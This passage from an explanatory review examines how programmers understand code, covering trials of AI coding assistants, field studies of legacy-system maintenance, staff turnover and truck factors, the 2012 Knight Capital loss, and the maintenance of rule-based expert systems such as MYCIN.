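| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | not applicable |

Participants understood the code better when they wrote it alone, at least by this measure. They also gained some understanding when they used a chatbot, presumably because they had to describe the problem, judge the answers and fit the code in. The advantage of writing alone was only just statistically significant, and it was modest compared with the time saved. The chatbot cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, but people missed one error in five in the AI-assisted code, compared with about one in nine in their own.

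Even the programmers who had written a single method earlier in the same session failed to find more than a tenth of the errors in it. Much of their advantage came from remembering what the code had looked like, and Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may partly have measured memory instead of understanding. This matters for old programs because programmers forget the code they wrote.

Participants used the chatbot in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Those who pasted in the task description without rephrasing it and copied most of their solution from the chatbot took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Participants were partly aware of the difference. Of 33 participants, 12 rated their understanding higher for the code they wrote alone, 18 gave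 both the same rating, and 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a more hands-off way of working. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs.

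| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise the code they had just submitted. But they were as good as the other group at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what a maintainer needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves. The first explanation is not very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

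The students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users started from more complete programs but understood them less well, and Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that these two effects cancelled out. Agent users who reviewed changes file by file scored higher on the questions (78%) than those who let changes through automatically (62%). Those who reviewed changes also knew more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing may not have caused the difference.

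In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores on a later quiz of 50% for those with the assistant and 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think that developers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

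The results again seemed to depend on how the developers used the assistant. Four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the figures are only suggestive.

Better tools could also help programmers understand generated code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary chatbot in the editor. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment doesn't compare using Ivie with writing the code oneself.

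Explanations take effort to use, though. White and colleagues had 20 students read Java code of about 30 to 70 lines, with and without an AI chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button. Slower responses suggest that the main task takes more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, although the students did not report working harder. Their understanding did not improve, but scores were close to the maximum either way, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

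These trials suggest that writing code helps people understand it, and that they can get part of this benefit by engaging closely with code an AI has written. The trials don't reliably measure how much understanding people lose when an AI writes the code. The models in the first three trials (Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) were well behind the best models of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues think better models could either reduce understanding further by leaving people less to correct, or improve it by producing code closer to what people expect.

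### The size of the programs

Most comprehension experiments use code that fits on a screen or two. Pennington's first programs had 15 lines, Oertel and colleagues' tasks required one method each, and the participants who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' study ended up with about 125 lines of JavaScript. Tests on such code mainly measure local readability. A participant can find an error in an invoice calculation without working out which other parts of a billing system rely on the result.

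The trial by Qiao and colleagues came closer to real maintenance. Fifteen graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines, the first without AI and the second with the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot. After each feature, they answered questions such as which files they would need to change for a new error message and what would happen if they removed a particular block of code.

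Copilot helped the students work faster and pass more tests, but their understanding did not improve significantly. Everyone used Copilot second, after up to half an hour in the same application, which should have raised their scores, though fatigue may have lowered them. The students who understood the application better switched from writing code back to reading code 4.7 times as often as the others. Those who gained the most speed and accuracy from Copilot also seemed to get better at knowing where to make a change and worse at predicting its effects. With so few students, neither trend was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

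Even 3,818 lines is small for a program in long use. Qiao and colleagues cite work by Levy and Feitelson, who found that developers gradually build up layers of knowledge about a large system's structure and behaviour. A session of an hour or two cannot reproduce that process. The professionals in Pennington's study spent 45 minutes on 200 lines and still got about half the questions wrong. At the same pace, one person working full time would need about four years to read the two million lines that Linux had reached by 2000, and the code would change during that time.

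Anyone who maintains a system of that size has to leave most of it unread. They must decide which parts a change could affect, and a wrong decision can do damage even if they understand every line they look at. Experiments with short programs don't test this decision, because the researchers have already chosen the code.

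## Field studies of legacy systems and the people who maintain them

In field studies, researchers observe programmers doing their ordinary work on large programs, where the programmers have to find the relevant code themselves. This makes the studies more realistic than experiments, but researchers can usually record only how long someone looked at the code, not whether they understood it.

### Time spent understanding code

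The best-known early figures on how maintainers spend their time come from a survey that Fjeldstad and Hamlen published in 1983. According to Rugaber's *Program Comprehension* (1995), they found that people spent 47% of their time on understanding the program when making enhancements and 62% when making corrections. This included reading documentation, scanning code and working out what to change. Later writers have sometimes blurred these figures. Nelson's *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension* (1996) first reports them correctly but then concludes that understanding takes "between 47% and 62% of maintenance resources", which treats results for two kinds of task as a range for all maintenance.

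In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015) sought firmer evidence than such estimates by recording every keystroke and mouse movement that 18 volunteers made in Pharo, an editor for the programming language Smalltalk. They counted pauses of more than a second as time spent understanding the program, but discarded breaks of more than five minutes.

By this method, understanding took about 70% of the time, nearly all of it (65.5 percentage points) in pauses. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pauses must have been daydreaming or glances at a phone, but they also did not count time spent reading documentation outside the editor. They thought these errors would roughly cancel out, but had not yet checked this by observing people.

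Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, applied much the same method to 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies. They worked on seven projects of 300,000 to 11 million lines of code, and the researchers recorded their activity for two weeks, including their use of web browsers and document editors.

| | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
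| Participants | 18 (7 professionals) | 78 (all professionals) |
| Time recorded | 197 hours | 3,148 hours |
| Understanding | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Navigation | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Editing | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Everything else | 21.7% | 13.4% |

The studies' results differ partly because of who took part. Three PhD students supplied more than 85% of Minelli and colleagues' recorded time, and the share of time each spent on understanding ranged from 53% to 75%. How the studies classify navigation (moving around the code or searching for something) matters even more. Programmers often navigate in order to understand. If navigation counts as understanding, the total is 73% for Minelli and colleagues and 82% for Xia and colleagues, which reverses the order of the two studies.

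Xia and colleagues' 58% also covers more than reading the program. Only about 20 percentage points came from the code editor, while 27 came from web browsers and 10 from documents. Browser time included reading emails about bugs and looking up how to connect to a database, tasks a programmer might have to do even if the program were tidy.

Studies of set tasks have produced lower figures. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Ko and colleagues in which ten people spent about 35% of their time on understanding. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) found a median share of 50% across 34 individual changes, with wide variation. Understanding seems to take a large part of a programmer's time, but the exact share depends on the task and on what the researchers count.

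These figures provide little evidence about whether programs become harder to understand as they age. Xia and colleagues did find that people spent a larger share of their time understanding code in released projects than in projects still in development, as the law of increasing complexity would predict. But maintenance often consists of small changes to existing code, so it would involve more reading and less writing even if the code were well structured.

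### Why some code takes so long to understand

Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand code. Two of the researchers replayed each session and assigned one or more causes for the time spent, using a list based on interviews with ten of the developers.

| Cause | Share of long sessions |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate comments | 46% |
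| Repeated web searches | 42% |
| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 40% |
| Meaningless names | 38% |
| Very long classes or methods | 32% |
| Inconsistent coding style | 21% |
| Code spread over a hierarchy of classes | 19% |
| Searching through many documents | 6% |

Most of these causes would not affect cyclomatic complexity. One method read five files through variables named `br1` to `br5`, and developers kept going back to the definitions to see which was which. Another case showed the sort of damage Parnas described. Several people had extended a class for sending emails, each in their own style, and it ended up with variables called `user_name`, `UserName`, `userName` and `User_Name`. A developer had to trace each one to find out what it meant.

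The table doesn't show how much time each problem added, because Xia and colleagues did not examine short sessions for comparison. Perhaps half of the short sessions also involved code without comments.

Five of the ten interviewees also mentioned unfamiliarity with the business that the program served as a difficulty, but the researchers did not assign it to any of the 200 sessions. It may have been rare or hard to spot in a replay, where someone who doesn't know why a fund transfer has a certain rule looks much like someone struggling with the code.

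Two interviewees who had led a project to rebuild legacy systems said that such systems always had little or no documentation, and that their developers spent more than 90% of their time trying to understand them. That figure is an estimate from memory, but it suggests that averages across ordinary projects understate how much time developers spend understanding the oldest programs.

Documentation doesn't help much if people distrust it. *Source Code Comprehension* describes a study by Maalej and colleagues, who observed and interviewed 28 professionals and surveyed 1,477 others. They found that developers trusted source code more than documentation. According to Nelson, this can lead an organisation to let its manuals go out of date, until it eventually has to consult the program to find out how its own procedures work.

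### Forgetting and staff turnover

People who wrote a program also lose their understanding of it over time. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with files they had worked on, and compared the answers with the projects' change records. They tested whether familiarity followed the forgetting curve that psychologists use for other kinds of memory:

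R = e^(−t/S)

R is the share of a file that a person still remembers, t is the time since they last worked on it, and S is the strength of the memory. If S were 60 days, a developer would remember 61% of the file after a month, 37% after two months and 5% after six.

Krüger and colleagues concluded that the forgetting curve applied only partly. Developers who had edited a file more often, or had written more of it, tended to remember it better. The main limitation is that developers rated their own familiarity without having to demonstrate it. A person may also forget the details of a file but remember its purpose, which could be enough to find the right place for a change.

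Many of the people who could remember have left. Xia and colleagues cite studies reporting annual staff turnover of 20% to 35% at IT companies. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 11% of a team would remain after ten years at the lower rate, and about 1% at the higher rate. Real teams probably keep more people than this, because those who have stayed a long time are often less likely to leave. But one person Xia and colleagues interviewed, who worked on a program in maintenance, said colleagues were always moving to newer projects. The code had few comments, so the remaining developers had to work out the relevant parts again for each request.

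Departures may also affect quality. In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects*, Mockus (2010) studied one large software project and found that customers were more likely to report defects in code when people had recently left the organisation. This fits Naur's theory, but reorganisations and budget cuts can cause both departures and defects, so the result doesn't prove that lost knowledge was responsible.

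Nelson reports that staff do not easily move in and out of teams that maintain poorly documented systems, because newcomers take so long to learn the systems. A company can respond by keeping the same people on the same program, which preserves knowledge for a while but leaves the company dependent on a few people.

### The truck factor

The truck factor measures this dependence. It is the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would leave a project in serious trouble. Researchers usually treat a project as being in trouble when more than half of its files have no remaining author who knows them. Suppose four people maintain a program of ten files:

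| Files | People who know them |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Ana |
| 5 and 6 | Ana and Ben |
| 7 | Ben |
| 8 and 9 | Chloe |
| 10 | Dev |

If Ana leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 4, which make up 40% of the program. No other single departure would do as much damage. If Ben leaves as well, nobody knows files 1 to 7, which make up 70%. The truck factor of this four-person team is therefore 2.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects. They used change records to identify each file's main authors, then removed the developer with the most files, then the next, until more than half the files had no author left. The truck factor, which is the number of developers removed, was 1 or 2 in 65% of the projects.

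The researchers also asked the projects' developers about these estimates. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the people identified were the main authors, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing them would cause the project serious trouble. Authorship is an imperfect sign of knowledge, because someone who wrote a file six years ago may have forgotten it, and a colleague who wrote none of it may know it well from reviewing every change.

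In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 had lost all their main developers. New developers took over 128 of those (41%) and kept them going.

These cases count against the strongest reading of Naur's claim that a program dies when its team breaks up, because new developers kept developing programs whose main authors had left. Many of them already used the software, though, so they had some idea of what it was for, and some may have had help from the departing developers. They may also have understood only the parts they needed. The other 187 projects don't show that revival was impossible, since perhaps nobody wanted to try.

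### What owners value in legacy systems

Research on legacy systems tends to assume they are a problem. In *How Do Professionals Perceive Legacy Systems and Software Modernization?*, Khadka, Batlajery and colleagues (2014) asked whether people in industry agreed. They interviewed 26 practitioners, then surveyed 198 more to check the interview findings.

The practitioners valued their legacy systems highly, describing them as essential to the business, reliable and fast. Their reasons for replacing such systems included maintenance costs, the difficulty of adapting to new requirements, and a shortage of people and documents that could explain the code. The obstacles to replacement were organisational as well as technical.

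A legacy system can easily be both reliable and poorly understood. A payroll program that has run every month for thirty years has met most of the cases it will ever meet, and its owners have fixed the faults that showed up. They can reasonably trust it to keep doing the same job even if nobody can explain how it works. But its record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave after someone changes the program or its surroundings, because it has never run under the new conditions. Practitioners who keep a system may also be inclined to defend it, and owners whose systems failed badly enough to be replaced are less likely to appear in studies of legacy systems.

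### The Knight Capital loss of 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to stock exchanges. SMARS once used a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as exchanges filled the child orders, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

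In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that it could use it for something else. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. An invented two-line version shows what this did:

```python
while filled < order.quantity:
    filled = filled + send_child_order(order)
```

If someone moves the counting elsewhere, the second line only sends an order, and `filled` never changes, so the loop never ends. Both versions are easy to read and have a cyclomatic complexity of 2.

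The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight's developers wrote code to replace Power Peg as they prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. They reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. "Yes" was now supposed to mean that the order was for the new programme.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

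On the morning of 1 August, SMARS received some customers' pre-market orders. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then received 212 parent orders with the flag set, and began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this to SMARS. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each parent order. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold but did not have.

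Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account soon after the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. While SMARS kept trading, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg, and the flag now activated it there too.

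The missed server was a deployment error, and would have been one even if everyone at Knight had understood SMARS perfectly. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the event. If the technician had copied the code to all eight servers, the fault from 2005 would probably never have mattered.

The 2005 change more likely involved a lack of understanding. Whoever moved the counter either did not realise that Power Peg depended on it or assumed that this no longer mattered, and the order does not establish which. But when Knight's developers reused the flag, they knew its old meaning and planned to delete the code it activated, which was correct as long as every server changed at the same time.

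The clearest failure of understanding came during the emergency, when the team removed the new code expecting this to help and made the problem worse. To predict this, they would have needed to know what the flag did in the old code, that Power Peg was still there, and that its counter no longer worked. They had only minutes, so even people who knew all of this might have made the same mistake.

Better safeguards could have limited the loss even if no one understood its cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule that requires such controls (SEC, 2013). The investigation concerned that rule, so the order focuses on controls and contains little about what individual engineers knew.

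The order contains no measurement of SMARS's complexity, so the loss does not confirm the law of increasing complexity, even though the case is sometimes told as a story about tangled code. The case does show why clean-up work can matter when a program is running well. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have given Knight no new feature, and leaving it in place caused no harm until nine years later.

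### AI tools for explaining legacy code

Programmers now often ask an AI tool about unfamiliar code before they ask a colleague. *GazePrinter* (2026), which presents a tool that shows newcomers where experts looked while reading a program, surveyed 34 people about what they used to understand programs. AI was the main resource for 57.5%, ahead of Google at 35%, while 37.5% mentioned asking people, often only as a backup. When asked how long they would need to understand a new codebase, 14 participants said hours and 8 said days.

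These answers are about people's habits and expectations, so they don't show whether the AI's explanations were right or whether people remembered them. The move away from asking colleagues could matter for old programs, because an AI tool can explain what the code does, but only a person may know the reason for a rule if it was never written down.

In a controlled trial by Qiao and colleagues, students using Copilot worked faster on an unfamiliar application but did not understand it significantly better. The gain in speed may not carry over to people who already know a program well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. It reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the developers took 19%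 longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The developers' mistaken impression is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people report that AI saves them time or helps them understand.

Neither trial tested AI explanations on a program whose original developers had all left, which is where such explanations might help most. A company could test this by giving some maintainers an AI tool and others only the code and documents, then asking both groups to predict the effects of several changes. It could repeat the questions a few months later, without the tool, to see what they remembered.

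Good explanations of the code would also leave some problems unsolved. An AI tool that read all of SMARS might have warned Knight that the old flag still activated Power Peg and that Power Peg no longer stopped. But it could not have found the missed server from the new code alone. Someone would have had to give it access to all eight servers and ask whether they were running the same program.

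## How readable rules combine into a rule base that is hard to follow

Power Peg stopped working because someone changed code elsewhere in the same program. In the 1970s and 1980s, people who built rule bases hoped to prevent this kind of accident by making each rule a separate piece of expert knowledge that someone could read, add or remove without touching the rest.

### The case for separate rules

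Many rule bases of the time were expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying human experts' rules. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe worked on one of the best known, MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their book on MYCIN, they argue that people need to be able to understand an expert system, however complex its task. Its builders can't specify all the knowledge at the start, so they improve the program in small steps, and at each step they need to know why the last version did well or badly. Specialists who don't know how the program works also give useful criticism. The program relies on rules of thumb because no good exact method exists, so people have to judge whether its reasoning makes sense.

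It mattered that rules were easy to change because rule bases seldom stop changing. Menzies's review *Knowledge maintenance* (1999) cites one project that always needed one more important change.

Buchanan and Shortliffe had assumed that an expert could always write a new rule without looking at the others, but they later had to qualify this. Some experts did better when they could see similar rules, mainly because it was hard to decide how much weight a new rule should carry. Experts also sometimes needed to know how the program would use a rule. In practice, a programmer made each change, reran old cases and took any problems back to the expert. MYCIN's developers therefore relied on testing as well as reading to find out what a new rule had done.

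The original idea is still current. *Background*, an introduction to rule engines in a recent software project's documentation, explains that "you just list out the rules" and the engine determines what to do from the facts.

### How a rule engine works

In an ordinary program, the programmer largely decides what happens next by putting instructions in order. In a rule base, the engine decides. All the rules share a working memory, which is a list of the facts that currently hold. A typical engine repeats these steps:

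1. **Match.** Compare every rule's conditions with working memory, and list the rules whose conditions all hold.
2. **Choose.** If several rules match, pick one by a fixed policy. One common policy is to prefer the rule with the most conditions, on the assumption that its author meant it for a special case. Another is to take the rule that comes first in the list.
3. **Fire.** Carry out the chosen rule's action, which usually adds, changes or removes a fact.
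4. **Repeat.** Go back to matching, and stop when no rule matches.

One rule affects another by changing a fact that the other tests, not by calling it by name, so a reader can't tell from a rule's text which rules will fire after it.

### A new rule for equipment orders

Suppose a company uses three rules to complete its customers' orders for computer equipment:

1. If the order has a server and no rack, add a rack.
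2. If the order has a rack and no power strip, add a rack power strip.
3. If the order has a rack and a power strip and is not yet approved, approve it.

The engine prefers the rule with the most conditions. Customers complain that they have nowhere to plug in their monitors, so someone adds a fourth rule:

4. If the order has a server, a monitor and no power strip, add a desk power strip.

A customer then orders a server and a monitor. The table shows what the engine does with the old rules and with the new set.

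| Cycle | Rules that match (old set) | Rule that fires (old set) | Rules that match (new set) | Rule that fires (new set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1: adds a rack | 1 and 4 | 4: adds a desk power strip |
| 2 | 2 | 2: adds a rack power strip | 1 | 1: adds a rack |
| 3 | 3 | 3: approves the order | 3 | 3: approves the order |

The rules used to fire in the sequence 1, 2, 3 and now fire in the sequence 4, 1, 3. Nobody edited rule 2, but it no longer fires because the order already has a power strip by the time it has a rack. The company approves a rack with no rack power strip, and the engine reports no error. Each of the four rules is easy to understand on its own.

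The result also depends on the engine's policy, which does not appear in any of the rules. If the engine took matching rules in the sequence listed, rules 1, 2 and 3 would fire in turn. The server would get its power strip, but the new rule would never fire for this order. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, thought that such implicit policies made rules less predictable, and designed a system in which programmers could state the policy for each kind of operation.

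The obvious fix is to make rule 2 check specifically for a rack power strip. Rule 2 then matches as soon as the order has a rack, but so does rule 3, which accepts any power strip. Rule 3 fires first because it has more conditions. The rules then fire in the sequence 4, 1, 3, 2, and the company approves the order before the rack power strip is on it, so someone has to change rule 3 as well.

Watching the program run may not reveal the original fault. A log would show rules 4, 1 and 3 firing, each for a good reason, and a reader would have to notice that rule 2 had not fired. Menzies criticises research that assumes people can understand a program if they can watch it execute. MYCIN could answer questions about rules it had not used, but the user had to think to ask them.

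### The number of possible interactions

A rule base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules to consider, so four rules form 6 pairs. XCON, a rule base for configuring computers, had 750 rules and 6,200 rules at different points in its history. Those rules form 280,875 and 19,216,900 pairs respectively, so about 8 times as many rules form about 68 times as many pairs. Someone who spent a minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need a little over two years for the smaller rule base and 160 years for the larger one.

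Most of that time would be wasted, because most pairs never interact. Two rules can affect each other directly only if one changes a fact that the other tests or changes. A rule that picks a keyboard layout and a rule that counts screws for a rack probably share no such fact. If each of 6,200 rules interacted with ten others, there would be 31,000 interacting pairs, or about one in every 620 pairs. The pair count therefore overstates the difficulty, much as it would for Linux's device drivers.

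The hard part is finding the pairs of rules that interact. A maintainer can search for every rule that mentions a power strip, which works well if few rules do. But Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their group's own rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules. In each, more than 90% of the rules drew conclusions about the same item, so a search for that item would return almost the whole rule base.

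Some faults involve more than two rules. After the repair to rule 2, the company approves the order too soon because rule 4 adds a power strip that lets rule 3 fire before rule 2. Without rule 4, rules 2 and 3 fire in the right order, so a maintainer who examined only those two would find nothing wrong. A rule base of 750 rules contains about 70 million groups of three. In *Rule Groupings*, a paper on checking expert systems for NASA, Mehrotra writes that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of rules. This is correct if groups of all sizes are counted together, although the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of rules.

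### Clancey's analysis of MYCIN

A maintainer who found every interaction between the rules might still not know what the rules were for. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, met this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, and it could explain why it was asking a question by displaying the rule it was trying to apply. Clancey expected a tutoring program to reuse these explanations, and was surprised by how little they helped students.

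MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it looked for rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions. Each unsettled condition became a new goal, and if no rule could settle it, the program asked the doctor. One of Clancey's examples is a rule about alcoholism. In paraphrase, it has these conditions:

1. The patient's infection is meningitis.
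2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the rule gives some weight to two kinds of bacteria, 0.3 to one and 0.2 to the other.

The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in order, so it had to establish that the patient had meningitis, and then that the meningitis was bacterial, before it considered alcoholism. The order therefore encoded a diagnostic strategy of working from general categories to specific ones. The fourth condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and only the fifth is the medical evidence that the rule is about. All five look alike on the page, and MYCIN had about 40 similar rules for bacterial meningitis. If a maintainer sorted the conditions alphabetically, the logic would stay the same,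 but the program could start asking doctors different questions.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which nobody had chosen for medical reasons. A reader could not tell from the text that only the order within a rule was deliberate.

The rules also left out the reasons for their conclusions. One rule stopped MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but did not record that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection is likely to kill the child. A maintainer who knows it can work out whether the rule should cover a new drug, while one who has only the rule would have to guess.

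Some terms had also become vague. The people who wrote MYCIN came to use "significance" to mean both evidence of an infection and a laboratory culture free of contamination. The program could still give correct answers, but Clancey thought the ambiguity made the rules harder to understand and modify.

When Clancey rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to "unravel" the rules. This fits Naur's view that programmers know things about a program that its text does not contain. But Clancey also found that physicians often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or took a long time to offer a tentative reason.

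A lack of documentation may partly explain why MYCIN was hard to follow. Clancey wrote that a rule base needs extensive documentation and good design, like any other program. But he also blamed the notation, because it presented conditions with quite different purposes in the same form. In NEOMYCIN he stored the medical categories separately from general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. He warned that experts might need a lot of help to sort their own knowledge this way.

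His evidence comes from one system, and a teacher may need more explanation than a maintainer does. He also did not measure how long changes to MYCIN took. Still, his examples show that every rule in a program can be readable on its own while the text lacks information needed to change the program safely.

### Automatic checks for faulty rules

Since people can't compare thousands of rules reliably, researchers wrote programs to do it. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, built an early one for ONCOCIN, a rule base that advised doctors on cancer treatment. It looked for four kinds of problem, illustrated here with equipment orders:

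| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply to the same case but give different results | One rule sets delivery of servers at two days, another at five |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply to the same case and give the same result | Two rules each add a rack for a server |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | One rule adds a rack for any server, another for a server with a monitor |
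| Missing rule | No rule covers a case that needs one | Rules set delivery times for small and large orders but not for medium ones |

The program grouped rules that decided the same thing in the same context and checked each group separately. It made a table of every combination of conditions. In one example, the dose of a drug depended on three conditions with two possible values each, which gave eight combinations. The program reported one pair of conflicting rules, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule. It did not report a conflict between two other rules that gave different doses for the same combination, because one was a default that the engine used only if the ordinary rules failed.

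During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found gaps that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of separate rules. The tables showed them how related rules worked together, which is a step towards understanding the whole system.

Preece and colleagues compared five checkers from the 1980s, including their own, COVER. The early ones mostly compared pairs of rules, so they missed problems that arise over a chain of rules. For example, if one rule classes every server as heavy equipment and another orders a lift for heavy equipment, a third rule that orders a lift for every server is redundant, but comparing the rules two at a time won't show it. Later checkers could follow such chains, but the computation required grows exponentially in the worst case.

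A thorough search for missing rules takes an especially large amount of computation. One rule base had only 144 rules, but they used 49 items with three possible values each, which gives 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER generated only about 11,000 because it tried only combinations of items that existing rules already connected. This makes the search practical, but COVER may miss a gap if no existing rule connects the items involved.

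Checkers also raise false alarms. Suwa and colleagues considered only one of their three kinds of inconsistency, conflict, certain to be an error. Programmers sometimes deliberately write a general rule as a fallback for a more specific one. Preece and colleagues thought a checker should report such pairs anyway, because the pairs may depend on rule order and fail under a different engine. A search for missing rules can also turn up impossible cases, such as pregnant men, so someone who knows the subject has to review the results.

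The faulty equipment order would probably escape these checks. Rules 2 and 4 do not contradict each other, since an order can contain both kinds of power strip. Preece and colleagues also restricted their analysis to rule bases in which adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The equipment rules break this restriction, because a server on its own gets a rack power strip but a server with a monitor does not. MYCIN's rules also fall outside the analysis, because they carried numerical weights, which Preece and colleagues excluded, and because they mixed medical knowledge with instructions about the order of questions. Preece and colleagues thought verification could do little for rule bases with this mixture.

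Checks of this sort cannot show that a rule is medically wrong or give the reason behind a correct one. Testing against real cases can find some of the wrong rules. Menzies describes a system that tested published theories about nerves and glands, written as networks of simple statements about which quantities raise or lower others. It found errors that nobody had noticed, using the same data that the theories' authors had published to support them. This is good evidence for his view that stating knowledge in a clear, high-level form does not by itself make its flaws obvious.

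### Grouping rules by machine

Another approach is to divide a large rule base into groups that people can study separately. In the method Mehrotra proposed for NASA, a program calculates a distance between each pair of rules, which is small if they share many items. It then shortens the distance between two rules if a third rule links them, and groups the closest rules. Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, also grouped rules automatically, and asked maintainers to concentrate on the facts that pass between groups.

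If 6,200 rules were divided evenly into 100 groups, there would be 189,100 pairs of rules within groups, about 1% of all pairs. A maintainer would still have to follow the facts that pass between groups, so grouping would greatly reduce the work only if there were few such facts.

In *MVP-CA Methodology for the Expert System Advocate's Advisor (ESAA)*, Mehrotra (1997) tried her tool for grouping similar rules on a 68-rule program that weighed the benefits and risks of building an expert system. Seeing similar rules side by side helped her find several faults. The program had one rule for a benefit-to-risk ratio below 1 and another for a ratio above 1, but none for exactly 1. Two rules had the same condition but different conclusions, and Mehrotra thought one would never fire if the engine took rules in order. Both might work as intended in an engine that let every matching rule fire in turn.

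This was more a demonstration than a test, since Mehrotra already knew that the program contained errors and did not compare the tool with careful reading. She also did some of the work by hand, such as abbreviating the program's questions and removing items that interfered with the grouping.

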